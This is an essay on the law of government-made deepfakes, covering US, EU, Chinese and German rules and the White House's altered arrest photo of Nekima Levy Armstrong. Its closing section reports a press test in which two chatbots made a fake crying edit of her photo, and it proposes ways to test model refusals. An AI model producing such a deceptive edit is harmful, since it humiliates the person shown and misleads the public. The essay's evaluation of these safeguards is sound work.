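States define "person" differently. Texas's general rules for interpreting its codes include government agencies in the term unless the context requires otherwise. The state's election deepfake law, which covers videos published within 30 days of an election, uses the word "person", although the law's criminal penalty fits an official better than an agency. California's courts tend to exclude government bodies from the term. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's supreme court held that public school districts were not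 "persons" under a law against defrauding the government. A developer therefore has to look up each state's definition, which is often in a separate statute.

### State laws and federal officials

Even a state whose ban on deceptive deepfakes expressly covered all government agencies could not simply enforce it against ICE. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court has stopped states from taxing or controlling federal operations without Congress's consent. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), for example, it held that a state could not punish a postal driver for lacking a state driving licence.

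An individual official's immunity from prosecution has limits. In *In re Neagle* (1890), California charged a deputy US marshal who had shot a man while guarding a Supreme Court justice. The Court upheld his release because federal law authorised him to protect the justice and he had done no more than was "necessary and proper".

A federal agent who used an AI-made profile picture in an approved investigation would pass this test fairly easily. An agent who made a fake nude of a critic should fail it, since no federal duty calls for that. The press officer who releases the riot video is a harder case because publicity is part of the job, but it is hard to see why a fabricated video would be necessary to do it.

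Congress has created another obstacle for victims who sue. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the United States generally replaces a federal employee as the defendant in state-law claims over something the employee did in the course of the job. The United States has kept its immunity from claims for libel and misrepresentation, so a marcher whom the video falsely showed throwing a stone might have nobody to claim damages from.

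Federal contractors have weaker protection from state law than federal agencies do. A state can usually apply a law that treats federal contractors like everyone else, unless the law in effect controls the federal government's own operations. A studio that makes videos for a federal agency therefore may not share the agency's immunity. State and city police have no constitutional immunity from their own state's laws, although the legislature can exempt them.

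### Why police need some exemption

A detective who poses as a fourteen-year-old online needs a profile picture. Using a real child's photograph could expose that child to harm, and a label that says "AI-generated" would end the operation. An unlabeled AI-made face avoids both problems. An officer who telephones a suspected trafficker using a synthetic voice has the same need for secrecy.

To identify a victim, investigators who find images of sexual abuse may have to send a picture to another police force, sometimes after cropping or altering it. They shouldn't risk prosecution for that.

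These needs are real but limited. The decoy has to fool the suspect during the operation, but not the judge afterwards. Victim identification requires permission to share an image, but rarely requires hiding that software altered it. If police publish a portrait of a missing child that AI has aged by six years, a label helps by warning the public that the face is partly a guess. None of this work requires the police to deceive the public about an event.

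### How far the American carve-outs go

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish online an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without their consent. The forgery must be indistinguishable from a real image to a reasonable viewer, what it depicts must not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must intend or cause harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a child and the publisher meant to humiliate the child or arouse someone.

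The Act exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency or a federal intelligence agency. This covers an investigator who shares an image to identify a victim. But "intelligence activity" does not have to involve a crime, so the exemption could also cover an intelligence agency that circulated a fake sexual image to discredit a foreign official.

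Other laws may forbid such an operation, in which case it isn't "lawfully authorized". Federal law, for example, bars covert action intended to influence American politics or public opinion. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act itself does not specify who must authorise the activity, require a warrant or make anyone responsible for reviewing how agencies use the exemption. A developer that relies on the exemption faces the same problem as with an "all lawful purposes" clause.

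The exemption probably covers threats too, because the Act punishes a threat to commit the offence, and an exempt publication is not an offence. An officer who threatened an informant with a fake nude could still be charged under other laws, such as those against extortion.

The Act's rules for platforms contain no exemption for police. A platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, whoever posted it. So a woman who finds a fake of herself can have it taken down without knowing or proving that an agency posted it.

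States word their exemptions differently. New York's law against disseminating intimate images, which has covered digitally created ones since 2023, exempts "lawful and common practices of law enforcement". Minnesota's law on intimate deepfakes exempts dissemination for an otherwise lawful criminal investigation or prosecution. Minnesota's version is better because it depends on the purpose of the dissemination, whereas police can make a practice common by repeating it.

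### The European exemption

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires the company that provides an AI system to mark AI-made output in a form that software can detect. Article 50(4) requires the organisation that uses the system to tell people that a deepfake is artificial, with a label they can see or hear. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that public authorities count as users. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark in place of a label.

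Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the detectable marks. Both duties now apply in full, although nobody has to label deepfakes made before August.

Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, neither duty applies if a law authorises the use for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. As the Commission's guidelines interpret it, this exemption is stricter than the American one. The law must specify the purposes and circumstances of the permitted use and protect third parties' rights, though it need not mention AI. The exemption can also cover public bodies other than the police.

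The exemption depends on how the software is used, not on who owns it. If a police force uses the same software to generate faces for decoy profiles and pictures for its press office, only the decoys can go unlabelled. The exemption also does not change the rules of evidence, so a defendant can still use them to find out how the police made the decoy. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the Act, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

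The EU AI Act's national security exclusion gives intelligence services a broader exemption. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also excludes AI used only for defence or national security. The EU Act excludes purely personal use as well, but the guidelines require the activity to be both personal and non-professional. A fake that a minister posts from a private account would therefore not qualify if it is about the ministry's work.

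The Act can apply to foreign governments. The guidelines extend the labelling duty to users abroad who foresee that people in the EU will see the result, and they give posting a deepfake on the open internet as an example. Read literally, that includes an American agency posting a deepfake on X. The Act exempts some foreign authorities, but Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* connects that exemption with police matters, so a publicity post probably would not qualify. Even so, a European regulator seems very unlikely to fine the Department of Homeland Security.

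Enforcement against European ministries could be weak too. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national regulator, and fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But under a provision reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, each member state decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined.

The Omnibus text published by the European Union also splits supervision. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises companies that develop both a model and the system built on it, but not their customers. If a police force made a fake with ChatGPT, the AI Office would check OpenAI's hidden marks and a national regulator would check the force's label.

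### Publicity about an arrest

Suppose police arrest a protester, and their press office uses AI to alter a photograph of her so that she appears to be crying, as the White House did with an arrest photograph in January 2026. Under the EU Act, the altered picture is a deepfake, and an exemption for investigating crime doesn't obviously cover it. The police have already found and arrested her, and the picture doesn't help prove the case against her, since a prosecutor couldn't properly offer it as evidence.

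The police could argue that a humiliating picture deters others and so helps to "prevent" crime. This argument has a little support, because under the guidelines an AI-written police warning about a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review, can be exempt if a law authorises it. But such a warning tells people about a danger they can avoid. A general duty to prevent crime is a poor basis for faking a prisoner's expression, because the authorising law has to specify the purpose and protect other people's rights. The press office should therefore have to label the picture.

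An appeal for witnesses is different because it is part of an investigation. The police have their own reasons to make it accurate, and a label would rarely hinder it.

The press office also could not avoid the label by calling the picture a joke. A deepfake that is evidently satirical still needs a disclosure, though a less intrusive one, and the guidelines apply the ordinary labelling rule to deepfakes that are both informative and creative.

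The rules for written announcements are looser. An AI-drafted press release about the arrest needs no label if a qualified person has reviewed its substance and the agency takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must check the facts, and so should catch a false sentence about her tears.

In the United States, the exemption makes little difference here, because the protester is clothed and isn't running for office, so neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor the typical state election law covers the picture. The government's own position under free speech law is a separate question.

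### A law with no exemption

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, contain no express exemption for the police. Services that generate synthetic content must add visible labels where the content could mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Users who post such content must declare it, and no organisation or individual may maliciously remove or conceal the labels. If a user asks, a service may provide output without a visible label, but the user must accept responsibility for labelling it and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

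As written, this binds officials more tightly than the American or European rules. But the Ministry of Public Security helped issue the measures, and police are among the authorities that enforce them. OpenAI found reports in which operators said they had used AI-made "screenshots" to support complaints against a critic. Those operators would have had little to fear from enforcement by their own colleagues. A developer should therefore look at who enforces a law as well as whom it exempts.

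| Law | Duty | Who is exempt | For what purpose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Don't publish intimate forgeries | Police at all levels; federal intelligence agencies | Authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity | No reviewer named; prosecutors decide whether to charge |
| New York intimate image law | Don't disseminate intimate images without consent | Police | "Lawful and common practices" | Prosecutors and courts |
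| Minnesota intimate deepfake law | Don't disseminate intimate deepfakes without consent | People acting for an investigation or prosecution | Otherwise lawful criminal cases | Prosecutors and courts |
| Nevada AB 73 | Disclose AI in election material | No express police exemption; agencies are probably outside its scope | Not applicable | Courts, if a depicted candidate seeks an injunction |
| New York S.8420-A | Disclose AI performers in adverts | Possibly agencies | Public service announcements | State authorities, through fines |
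| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers mark AI output | Providers of legally authorised systems | Detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime | AI Office or national regulators |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Users label deepfakes | Legally authorised users, including public bodies | The same | National regulators; the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU bodies |
| China's labelling measures | Services and users label synthetic content | Nobody expressly | Not applicable | Internet, telecoms, broadcasting and police authorities |

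### Bills on official deepfakes

The most direct American proposal is the *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act*, or REAL Act, which Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Pete Sessions introduced in the House in December 2025. It would stop federal officials, including the president and vice president, from publishing AI-made or AI-altered content without a plain disclaimer explaining how they made it. As FedScoop noted, the bill does not try to restrict the government's use of AI. Under it, the White House could still have posted the image of the crying protester, but with a label.

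The bill exempts minor edits such as cropping, routine text that staff have reviewed, and material not intended for the public. It also exempts what officials post on personal accounts, if the posts are unrelated to their duties. Content made for a classified purpose is exempt if the agency keeps a description to accompany any later unclassified release.

An official who broke the rule could face discipline, and a contractor could lose its contract. The president or agency head would have to retract the content as far as possible and, where possible, tell the same audience what had happened. Telling the same audience is valuable because a correction on an obscure web page rarely reaches the people who saw the fake. Agencies and the president would publish annual audits of their own compliance. The bill gives the person in the picture no right to sue.

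The REAL Act also lacks an exception for undercover work. A decoy profile on a public website is arguably a public release, and an ordinary police operation isn't classified, so an FBI agent might have to label the decoy's face. The sponsors could fix this by exempting approved criminal investigations, but not press or publicity work. They may not get the chance soon, because congress.wiki's *REAL Act*, last updated in May 2026, showed no progress after the day the bill was introduced.

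Two other proposals would ban AI impersonation of federal officials: U.S. Congress' *AI Impersonation Prevention Act of 2025* (2025) and a draft described by Rep. Lieu's office, which cites fakes of the White House chief of staff and the secretary of state. The Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, according to Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* (2026). That act would let victims sue over intimate forgeries, so it would not help a protester whose forged picture was humiliating but not intimate.

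One version of Utah's HB 276 would have the state adopt content-verification standards for its official websites, according to the Better Utah Institute. Such standards help people tell real government pages from forged ones. They offer less protection when the government itself publishes a fake image, because verification proves only that the image came from the government.

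## What the government speech doctrine permits and what still limits it

If no statute covers a humiliating official fake, the person it shows might turn to the Constitution. The First Amendment normally stops the government from favouring one viewpoint over another, but under the government speech doctrine, its Free Speech Clause doesn't require neutrality when the government itself is speaking. For example, a health department can tell people to stop smoking without giving equal space to tobacco companies.

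Governments could hardly function without some rule like the government speech doctrine. But the Supreme Court developed it in cases about beef advertisements, park monuments and license plates, none of which involved a government lying about one of its citizens.

### How the doctrine grew

*Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) concerned a federal programme that charged cattle sellers one dollar a head and spent some of the money on promotion, including the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Some ranchers objected to paying for it. The Court held that the campaign was government speech because federal officials controlled the message, and that people have no First Amendment right to avoid funding what the government says. Many of the ads credited "America's Beef Producers" without mentioning the government, but the majority thought this didn't matter to the ranchers' main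 claim. Justice David Souter, dissenting, would have let the government use the doctrine only when it identified itself as the speaker.

In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a Utah city with a donated Ten Commandments monument in its park turned down a monument from Summum, a small religious group. The Court held that a permanent monument in a public park is government speech even if a private donor paid for it. Otherwise the city might have had to accept every monument anyone offered or remove the ones it had.

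*Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015) extended the doctrine to specialty number plates, which drivers choose and pay extra for. The Court held, by five votes to four, that Texas could refuse a plate showing the Confederate battle flag because the designs on its plates were the state's own speech. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that nobody would take "Rather Be Golfing", which appeared on another Texas plate, for state policy.

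The Court then became more cautious in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). The government had refused to register the name of a rock band, The Slants, because it was an ethnic slur, and argued that registered trademarks were government speech. The Court rejected this argument and warned that the doctrine was "susceptible to dangerous misuse", because officials could silence views they disliked if they could turn private speech into government speech by approving it.

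The current test for government speech comes from *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022). Boston had let private groups raise flags outside City Hall for years, apparently without refusing anyone, until it turned down a man who asked to fly a Christian flag. To decide whether the flags were Boston's speech, the Court considered the history of this kind of expression, who the public would think was speaking, and how far the government had shaped the message. Boston had exercised almost no control, so the flags were private speech and the refusal was unconstitutional.

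A picture that White House staff make and post on the White House account easily passes this test. The replies are the speech of the people who wrote them, so the doctrine doesn't cover deleting them, and an official who deletes critical ones may violate the First Amendment.

### Why voters are supposed to be enough

The Court justifies the doctrine mainly by the government's accountability to voters. In *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000), it said that when a government promotes its own policies, voters who dislike the message can elect officials who will say something different.

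Electoral accountability works reasonably well for opinions. If a governor campaigns against wind farms, people can see who is speaking and judge the argument for themselves. But voters can't punish a lie they haven't noticed or a message they don't know is official, which was Souter's complaint about the beef advertisements. Electoral accountability also relies on voters to protect other people. A protester whom the government has smeared has only one vote, perhaps years later, in an election mostly about other things.

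Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?*, thinks the assumption that voters punish official falsehoods has "clearly broken down". He may be too gloomy about voters in general, but a remedy that depends on most people caring is weak protection for an unpopular minority.

In *Government Speech 2.0* (2010), Helen Norton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, and Danielle Citron argued that the government should have to make clear that it is the source of a message before it can claim the doctrine's protection. Norton's *The Government's Lies and the Constitution* (2015) argues that the constitutionality of an official lie should depend on how it affects its target. On her account, a lie can violate due process if it deprives somebody of life, liberty or property, and can violate the First Amendment if it coerces or punishes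 speech as a direct order would. She doesn't want courts to ban every official lie, since undercover policing and military deception depend on lying.

Norton's approach would cover an official who used a forged recording to get a critic sacked. It gives less protection to someone the government has only made to look ridiculous. Courts have been more reluctant to intervene than Norton would be, even in serious cases.

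### What the doctrine leaves in place

The government speech doctrine defeats only one objection to official speech, that the government has favoured a viewpoint. The Court said in *Summum* that other law can still restrict what officials say, and gave the First Amendment's ban on establishing a religion as an example. Statutes can restrict it too. The Hatch Act, for instance, limits political campaigning by most federal employees, though not by the president or vice president. So a government lawyer who tells a developer that an official deepfake is "government speech" has not yet shown that it is lawful.

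The clearest limit is the ban on coercion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it after a school shooting in Florida. It said she had told Lloyd's executives that she would be less interested in the company's other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Vullo could criticise the NRA as harshly as she liked, but couldn't use her regulatory power to make others punish it. An appeals court nevertheless ruled in 2025 that she was immune from damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

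Under *Vullo*, a police chief who posts a fake picture of a protester is probably only speaking, but if he sends it to the bar where she works and mentions the bar's liquor licence, he has started to coerce the bar.

The Equal Protection Clause can also limit what the government itself says. In *Anderson v. Martin* (1964), the Court struck down a Louisiana law that printed each candidate's race on the ballot. The labels were accurate, but by printing them the state was encouraging voters to discriminate. People usually cannot sue just because government speech offends them. In 2017, a federal appeals court threw out a Black lawyer's challenge to the Confederate emblem on Mississippi's flag because he had not shown that the state treated him unequally.

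Due process gives people defamed by officials less protection than it once appeared to. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in liquor shops forbidding sales to a woman he considered an excessive drinker, and the Supreme Court held that she was entitled to a hearing first. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), Louisville police had sent about 800 merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, who had been arrested but not convicted. The charge was later dismissed. The Court held that damage to reputation does not by itself violate due process. The plaintiff must also lose some legal right or status, a requirement lawyers call "stigma plus". The notices in *Constantineau* met this requirement because they took away the woman's right to buy alcohol, but the flyer had damaged only Davis's reputation.

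A state agency that published an AI-generated list of "likely rioters" would be in much the same legal position as the Louisville police in *Paul*. But if it used the list to revoke teachers' licences, the teachers could demand a hearing. *Paul* was a harsh decision even for paper flyers, and it is poorly suited to software that can produce a convincing flyer about anyone.

Due process gives more protection inside a criminal case. Prosecutors may not knowingly use false evidence to win a conviction. Police may lie to a suspect during questioning, and in *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969) the Supreme Court allowed a confession obtained partly by a false claim that the suspect's cousin had confessed. But some state courts treat fabricated exhibits differently from spoken lies. In *State v. Cayward* (1989), a Florida appeals court excluded a confession because police had shown the suspect forged laboratory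 reports. In *State v. Patton* (2003), a New Jersey court did the same because officers had played the suspect a fake recording of an eyewitness. The Florida judges worried, among other things, that forged documents might end up in official files and pass for real ones, a worry that applies at least as strongly to synthetic video.

### Publicity before a trial and hidden propaganda

A defendant is entitled to jurors who will decide on the evidence, so several rules limit what the prosecution may say in public. Under a Justice Department regulation, staff should not volunteer a defendant's photograph unless this serves a law enforcement purpose or the picture is already in the public record. Professional ethics rules bar prosecutors from making remarks likely to increase public condemnation of the accused, and require them to take reasonable care to stop police and others assisting them from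 doing so. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, cited such rules in *Attorney General Letitia A. James' Motion to Enforce Rules*, asking a federal court to make the government follow them in its prosecution of her.

These rules were written mainly for prosecutors, not White House press officers. When publicity threatens a fair trial, a judge can question jurors about what they have seen, move the trial or order the lawyers to stop talking, but will very rarely dismiss the case.

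Genuine photographs can do similar damage. According to *USA v. Ahmed Order June 12 2026* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted a woman's booking photograph on X with her name and the caption "ARRESTED: ASSAULT, SPITTING ON OFFICER". The post got more than 98,000 views. Prosecutors later reduced the felony charge to a misdemeanour, and she pleaded not guilty.

Since 1951, Congress has regularly barred agencies from spending appropriated money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, interprets this as banning, among other things, material that conceals its government source. In 2004, GAO found that the agency running Medicare had broken the rule with videos made to look like television news, in which a hired narrator signed off as though she were a reporter. The Justice Department disagreed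 and advised agencies that the ban didn't cover purely factual material.

The ban on covert propaganda would probably cover an agency that used a model to run a hundred accounts posing as citizens who praise its policies. It doesn't cover a lie the agency tells openly, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tests whether the source was concealed. The GAO also can't prosecute anyone, so enforcement depends largely on whether Congress is willing to act.

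### The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On 18 January 2026, protesters interrupted a service at Cities Church in St. Paul, Minnesota, because one of its pastors was reportedly a senior local ICE official. An ICE officer had recently shot and killed Renee Good in nearby Minneapolis. On 22 January, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead the protest. Her husband filmed the arrest. When she asked why an agent was recording her, the agent told her that the footage was "not going to be on Twitter", Gizmodo reports.

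That same morning, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a picture of the arrest on X in which Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. About 30 minutes later, the White House posted what looked like the same photograph, but with her sobbing, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version. The White House post called her a "far-left agitator" and did not disclose the edit, AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). The edit also darkened her skin, according to EFF's *Beware* (2026).

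Someone probably used AI to edit the picture, though nobody has established which tool. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told CBS News that AI editing was likely. The Intercept (2026) found that Google's watermark detector at first flagged the picture as edited with Google's tools, but gave different results in later tests. The legal analysis would be the same for an ordinary photo editor.

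The White House did not deny the alteration. Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, wrote on X, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." A spokesperson told NOTUS that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message" (*White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*).

That reply makes the doctrine easy to apply. The White House called the picture part of its own message and published it under its own name, so Levy Armstrong can't object that the post took sides, and the ban on covert propaganda doesn't help her. She would have to argue under defamation law that the picture was false and injured her.

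A defamation claim generally requires a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, made to other people, that harms her reputation. She must also show that the speaker was at fault. The picture is plainly about Levy Armstrong, and the White House published it.

The government would probably deny that the post was a statement of fact. The law protects satire that no reasonable person would believe, and the White House seems to have used the word "meme" to prepare that defence. In *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, Huamani (2026) reports that David Rand, a professor at Cornell, thought the label was an attempt to avoid criticism. The White House could also point to its earlier posts, including one described by Common Dreams, an altered picture of Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez captioned "Cryin' Jimmy".

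The parody defence is a poor fit for a realistic arrest photograph. NOTUS noted that viewers could detect the change only by comparing the photograph with the original. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, told Huamani that people who spend much of their time online would recognise a meme but "your grandparents" might not. A court should ask how ordinary readers would understand the image, and many of them have never seen the account's other jokes. Goldman called the parody argument "sophistry" but thought the government might well win with it.

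Levy Armstrong would have more trouble proving harm to her reputation. As Goldman observes, people often cry when they are arrested, and nobody thinks much less of them for it. She could answer that the tears made a protest leader look frightened or sorry for what she had done, when, according to her lawyer Jordan Kushner, she had been "completely calm and composed and rational". In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that changing a speaker's words can support a libel claim if it materially changes the meaning. Altering a photograph to make a calm person appear to cry arguably changes its meaning in the same way.

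She is probably a public figure, at least for this protest, so she would also have to prove "actual malice". Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), this means showing that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Gizmodo describes the standard as requiring an intent to harm her reputation, but *Sullivan* does not require that. Whoever added the tears knew they were false, but Vance might say he thought the picture was real.

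These questions may not matter, because the Westfall Act would probably substitute the United States for the press officer as the defendant, and the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims "arising out of" libel, slander or misrepresentation. The substitution applies only if he was acting within the scope of his employment, but courts interpret that scope broadly. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that a congressman was acting within it when he told a reporter, while explaining the breakdown of his marriage, that a Muslim civil rights group raised money for Hezbollah. Posting pictures on the official account falls much more clearly within a press officer's job.

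Other claims run into trouble as well:

- "False light", a privacy claim that suits misleading pictures, is unavailable under Minnesota law because the state's supreme court declined to recognise it in 1998. Even elsewhere, the libel exclusion might defeat it.
- The Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people can't claim damages from federal officers for retaliating against their speech, unless Congress provides for it.
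- The Privacy Act requires agencies to take reasonable care that many of the personal records they release are accurate. Courts have held that the president's immediate staff are not an "agency". If DHS had released the fake, she would still have had to prove financial loss.

She would have had a better chance against local police. In *Carradine v. State* (1994), Minnesota's supreme court held that a state trooper was immune from a libel suit over his arrest report, but not over what he told the press. A Minnesota officer could therefore be liable for damages over the same doctored picture when a White House employee would not be, and I can't think of a good reason for the difference.

 

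### What the photograph has done in court

The photograph has so far mattered mainly in the criminal case against her. In early February, Kushner asked the court to loosen the conditions of her release and cited the photograph as evidence of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith", according to The New Republic's *White House's AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*. He had already told CBS News that it was prejudicing potential jurors. Anna Bower, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, suggested that it might count as a "prejudicial extrajudicial statement", Common Dreams reported. Jurors who remember a weeping suspect may take the tears as a sign of remorse, and therefore guilt.

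Levy Armstrong and her co-defendants are charged with conspiring against, and interfering with, the right to worship. The government alleges a "coordinated takeover-style attack" that made congregants flee in fear, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Levy-Armstrong et al*. In August the defendants filed joint motions to dismiss for vindictive and selective prosecution and for outrageous government misconduct, and the government opposed both in October, according to the docket in NACDL's *United States v. Levy-Armstrong et al*. All 38 remaining defendants have pleaded not guilty. Hearings on dozens of motions began on 3 November, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026).

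The photograph seems unlikely to end the prosecution by itself. To prove vindictiveness, the defendants must connect the hostility to the decision to charge them, and the White House press office doesn't make that decision. A misconduct claim requires government behaviour that "shocks the conscience", which courts have seldom found. The photograph is more useful as one piece of evidence among several, or as a reason to question jurors carefully.

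Noem had already published the real photograph of Levy Armstrong, so anyone could compare it with the altered one. As EFF points out, the public might otherwise never have learned what happened. The video taken by Levy Armstrong's husband would have helped, but most people under arrest don't have a relative filming.

### Official neutrality in Germany

German constitutional law, by contrast, requires ministers to stay neutral between political parties when they use the authority or resources of their office, though they may still defend their policies and answer critics. The Federal Constitutional Court derives this duty from the parties' right to compete on equal terms.

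In 2015 Germany's education minister, Johanna Wanka, used her ministry's website to call for a "red card" for the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that was planning a demonstration against Chancellor Angela Merkel. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that Wanka had violated the party's rights. She could correct false claims about the government, but she could not use official resources to respond to an attack on the government with a similar attack. In 2022 the court ruled against Merkel for using an official appearance abroad to condemn the election of a state premier with AfD votes.

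A separate duty of objectivity protects people and groups that are not political parties. In 2015 the mayor of Düsseldorf switched off the lights on public buildings during an anti-Islam march and urged residents to do the same. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2017 that this was unlawful because officials should take part in public debate by making arguments.

German law also protects a person's image. In 2005 the Constitutional Court considered a magazine's satirical photomontage that subtly stretched the face of Ron Sommer, a former head of Deutsche Telekom. It held that people have a right not to have photographs of them manipulated in ways viewers can't detect, even in satire. Unlike the publisher in that case, a ministry has no free speech rights to weigh against those of the person pictured, so someone in Levy Armstrong's position in Germany would have a strong case. She could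 ask an administrative court to order the ministry to remove the picture and not to publish it again.

The German rules have drawbacks. They can stop elected politicians from saying plainly what they think of an extremist party, and one judge dissented in the Merkel case because she thought governing was inevitably political. Courts must also make the difficult distinction between a minister speaking as a minister and the same person speaking as a party politician. Americans might reasonably prefer to let officials be partisan. They could still adopt a duty not to falsify a citizen's photograph, because that duty doesn't depend on neutrality.

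## Setting rules for official images and messages

American law does not generally stop officials from falsifying a citizen's photograph, but a developer can forbid it as a condition of using its tools. It can also require labels, put hidden marks in every file, and stop agencies from posing as ordinary people. These rules bind only the agencies that use the developer's products.

### The tools agencies use

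A White House budget office memorandum requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to publish an inventory of its AI tools, according to Nextgov. Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos* reports that the inventory released in January 2026 lists Adobe Firefly and Google's Veo 3 video generator for public affairs material, with an estimated 100 to 1,000 licences. Staff use Veo through Flow, a Google program that can assemble whole films with dialogue and background noise. According to an earlier inventory, DHS (2025), employees were already allowed to make images with commercial generators in their daily work.

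The inventory doesn't connect any tool to any post. Government Technology found it impossible to verify which company's product made a particular clip, or even whether AI made it. By October 2025, PolitiFact had counted 36 posts using AI on President Trump's Truth Social account, including 12 that degraded his opponents, but there too it was often unclear who had made the images.

The published terms of the main suppliers don't exempt officials. Google bans impersonating someone without disclosure and making misleading claims about governmental processes, but only if the user does so "in order to deceive". Adobe (2026) bans deceptive content "that could lead to real-world harm". OpenAI bans using people's likenesses without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Anthropic bans misleading information about a person or event, whatever the motive. An agency's own contract may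 replace any of these terms.

A press office could get around Google's rule by saying it was joking, and around Adobe's by saying that adding fake tears to a picture hurt nobody. OpenAI's rule is harder to evade because it depends on how viewers might understand the picture. Developers writing rules for government press offices should use a test like OpenAI's.

### A test with one photograph

A written rule has little effect if the model doesn't follow it. In January 2026, after the White House posted its altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, Gizmodo tried to get several chatbots to edit her picture to show her crying. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT made the edit, and Grok was down. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused, and Claude's reply said such an edit "could be used to misrepresent someone".

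The test shows that an ordinary user could get this edit from two of the most popular chatbots. The refusals are weaker evidence, because Gizmodo didn't report its wording or how often it tried, and a chatbot may answer the same request differently the next time. If Gizmodo tried only once, a chatbot that usually complies might have happened to refuse. Anthropic also had no image generator at the time, so Claude offered less capability to misuse than the other chatbots. The test didn't include Veo or Firefly, and it can't show which tool the White House used.

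A developer could run a much better test by requesting the same kind of edit for a hundred arrest photographs, in varied wording, using the model versions that agencies buy. It should also request harmless edits, such as brightening a dark picture, because otherwise a model that refuses to edit any photograph of a person would get a perfect score.

### Consent and visible labels

Consent works well for a patient who appears in a hospital leaflet, but a developer should not accept it from people in custody as a reason to alter their pictures. Someone under arrest may sign a release form because she hopes the officers will treat her better. But requiring consent for every likeness would let politicians veto caricatures of themselves. OpenAI's rule avoids this because it applies only where the result could pass as authentic.

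A model usually can't check whether the person in a photograph has consented to an edit. If the photograph shows officers leading a woman away, that is enough reason for the model to refuse to change her expression, even though she may have uploaded it herself.

Visible labels are simple, but OpenAI tells users they can get one by asking for it in the prompt, which a press office that wants to mislead people won't do. A developer could turn labels on by default for government accounts and require agencies to keep them on the picture itself, because a caption disappears when somebody reposts the image. The label should also explain the change, since "AI-edited" could describe either a brighter sky or an invented crime.

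Even a good label has limited effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on text and notes that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. A label on a picture of a weeping prisoner would tell viewers that the tears were fake, but the picture would still humiliate her.

### Marks inside the file

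Developers can also record a picture's origin in the file. Under an industry standard called C2PA, software attaches a record of how the picture was made or edited and signs it cryptographically so that others can verify who issued it. Adobe and OpenAI call these records Content Credentials. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that screenshots, resizing or uploads can remove them. For this reason, OpenAI has also added SynthID since May 2026. SynthID is a Google watermark hidden in the pixels, which survives such changes better but carries less information.

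Adobe forbids users from removing Content Credentials, but it promises to apply them automatically only to material "fully generated" by Firefly. A real photograph edited to show someone crying might therefore not get them.

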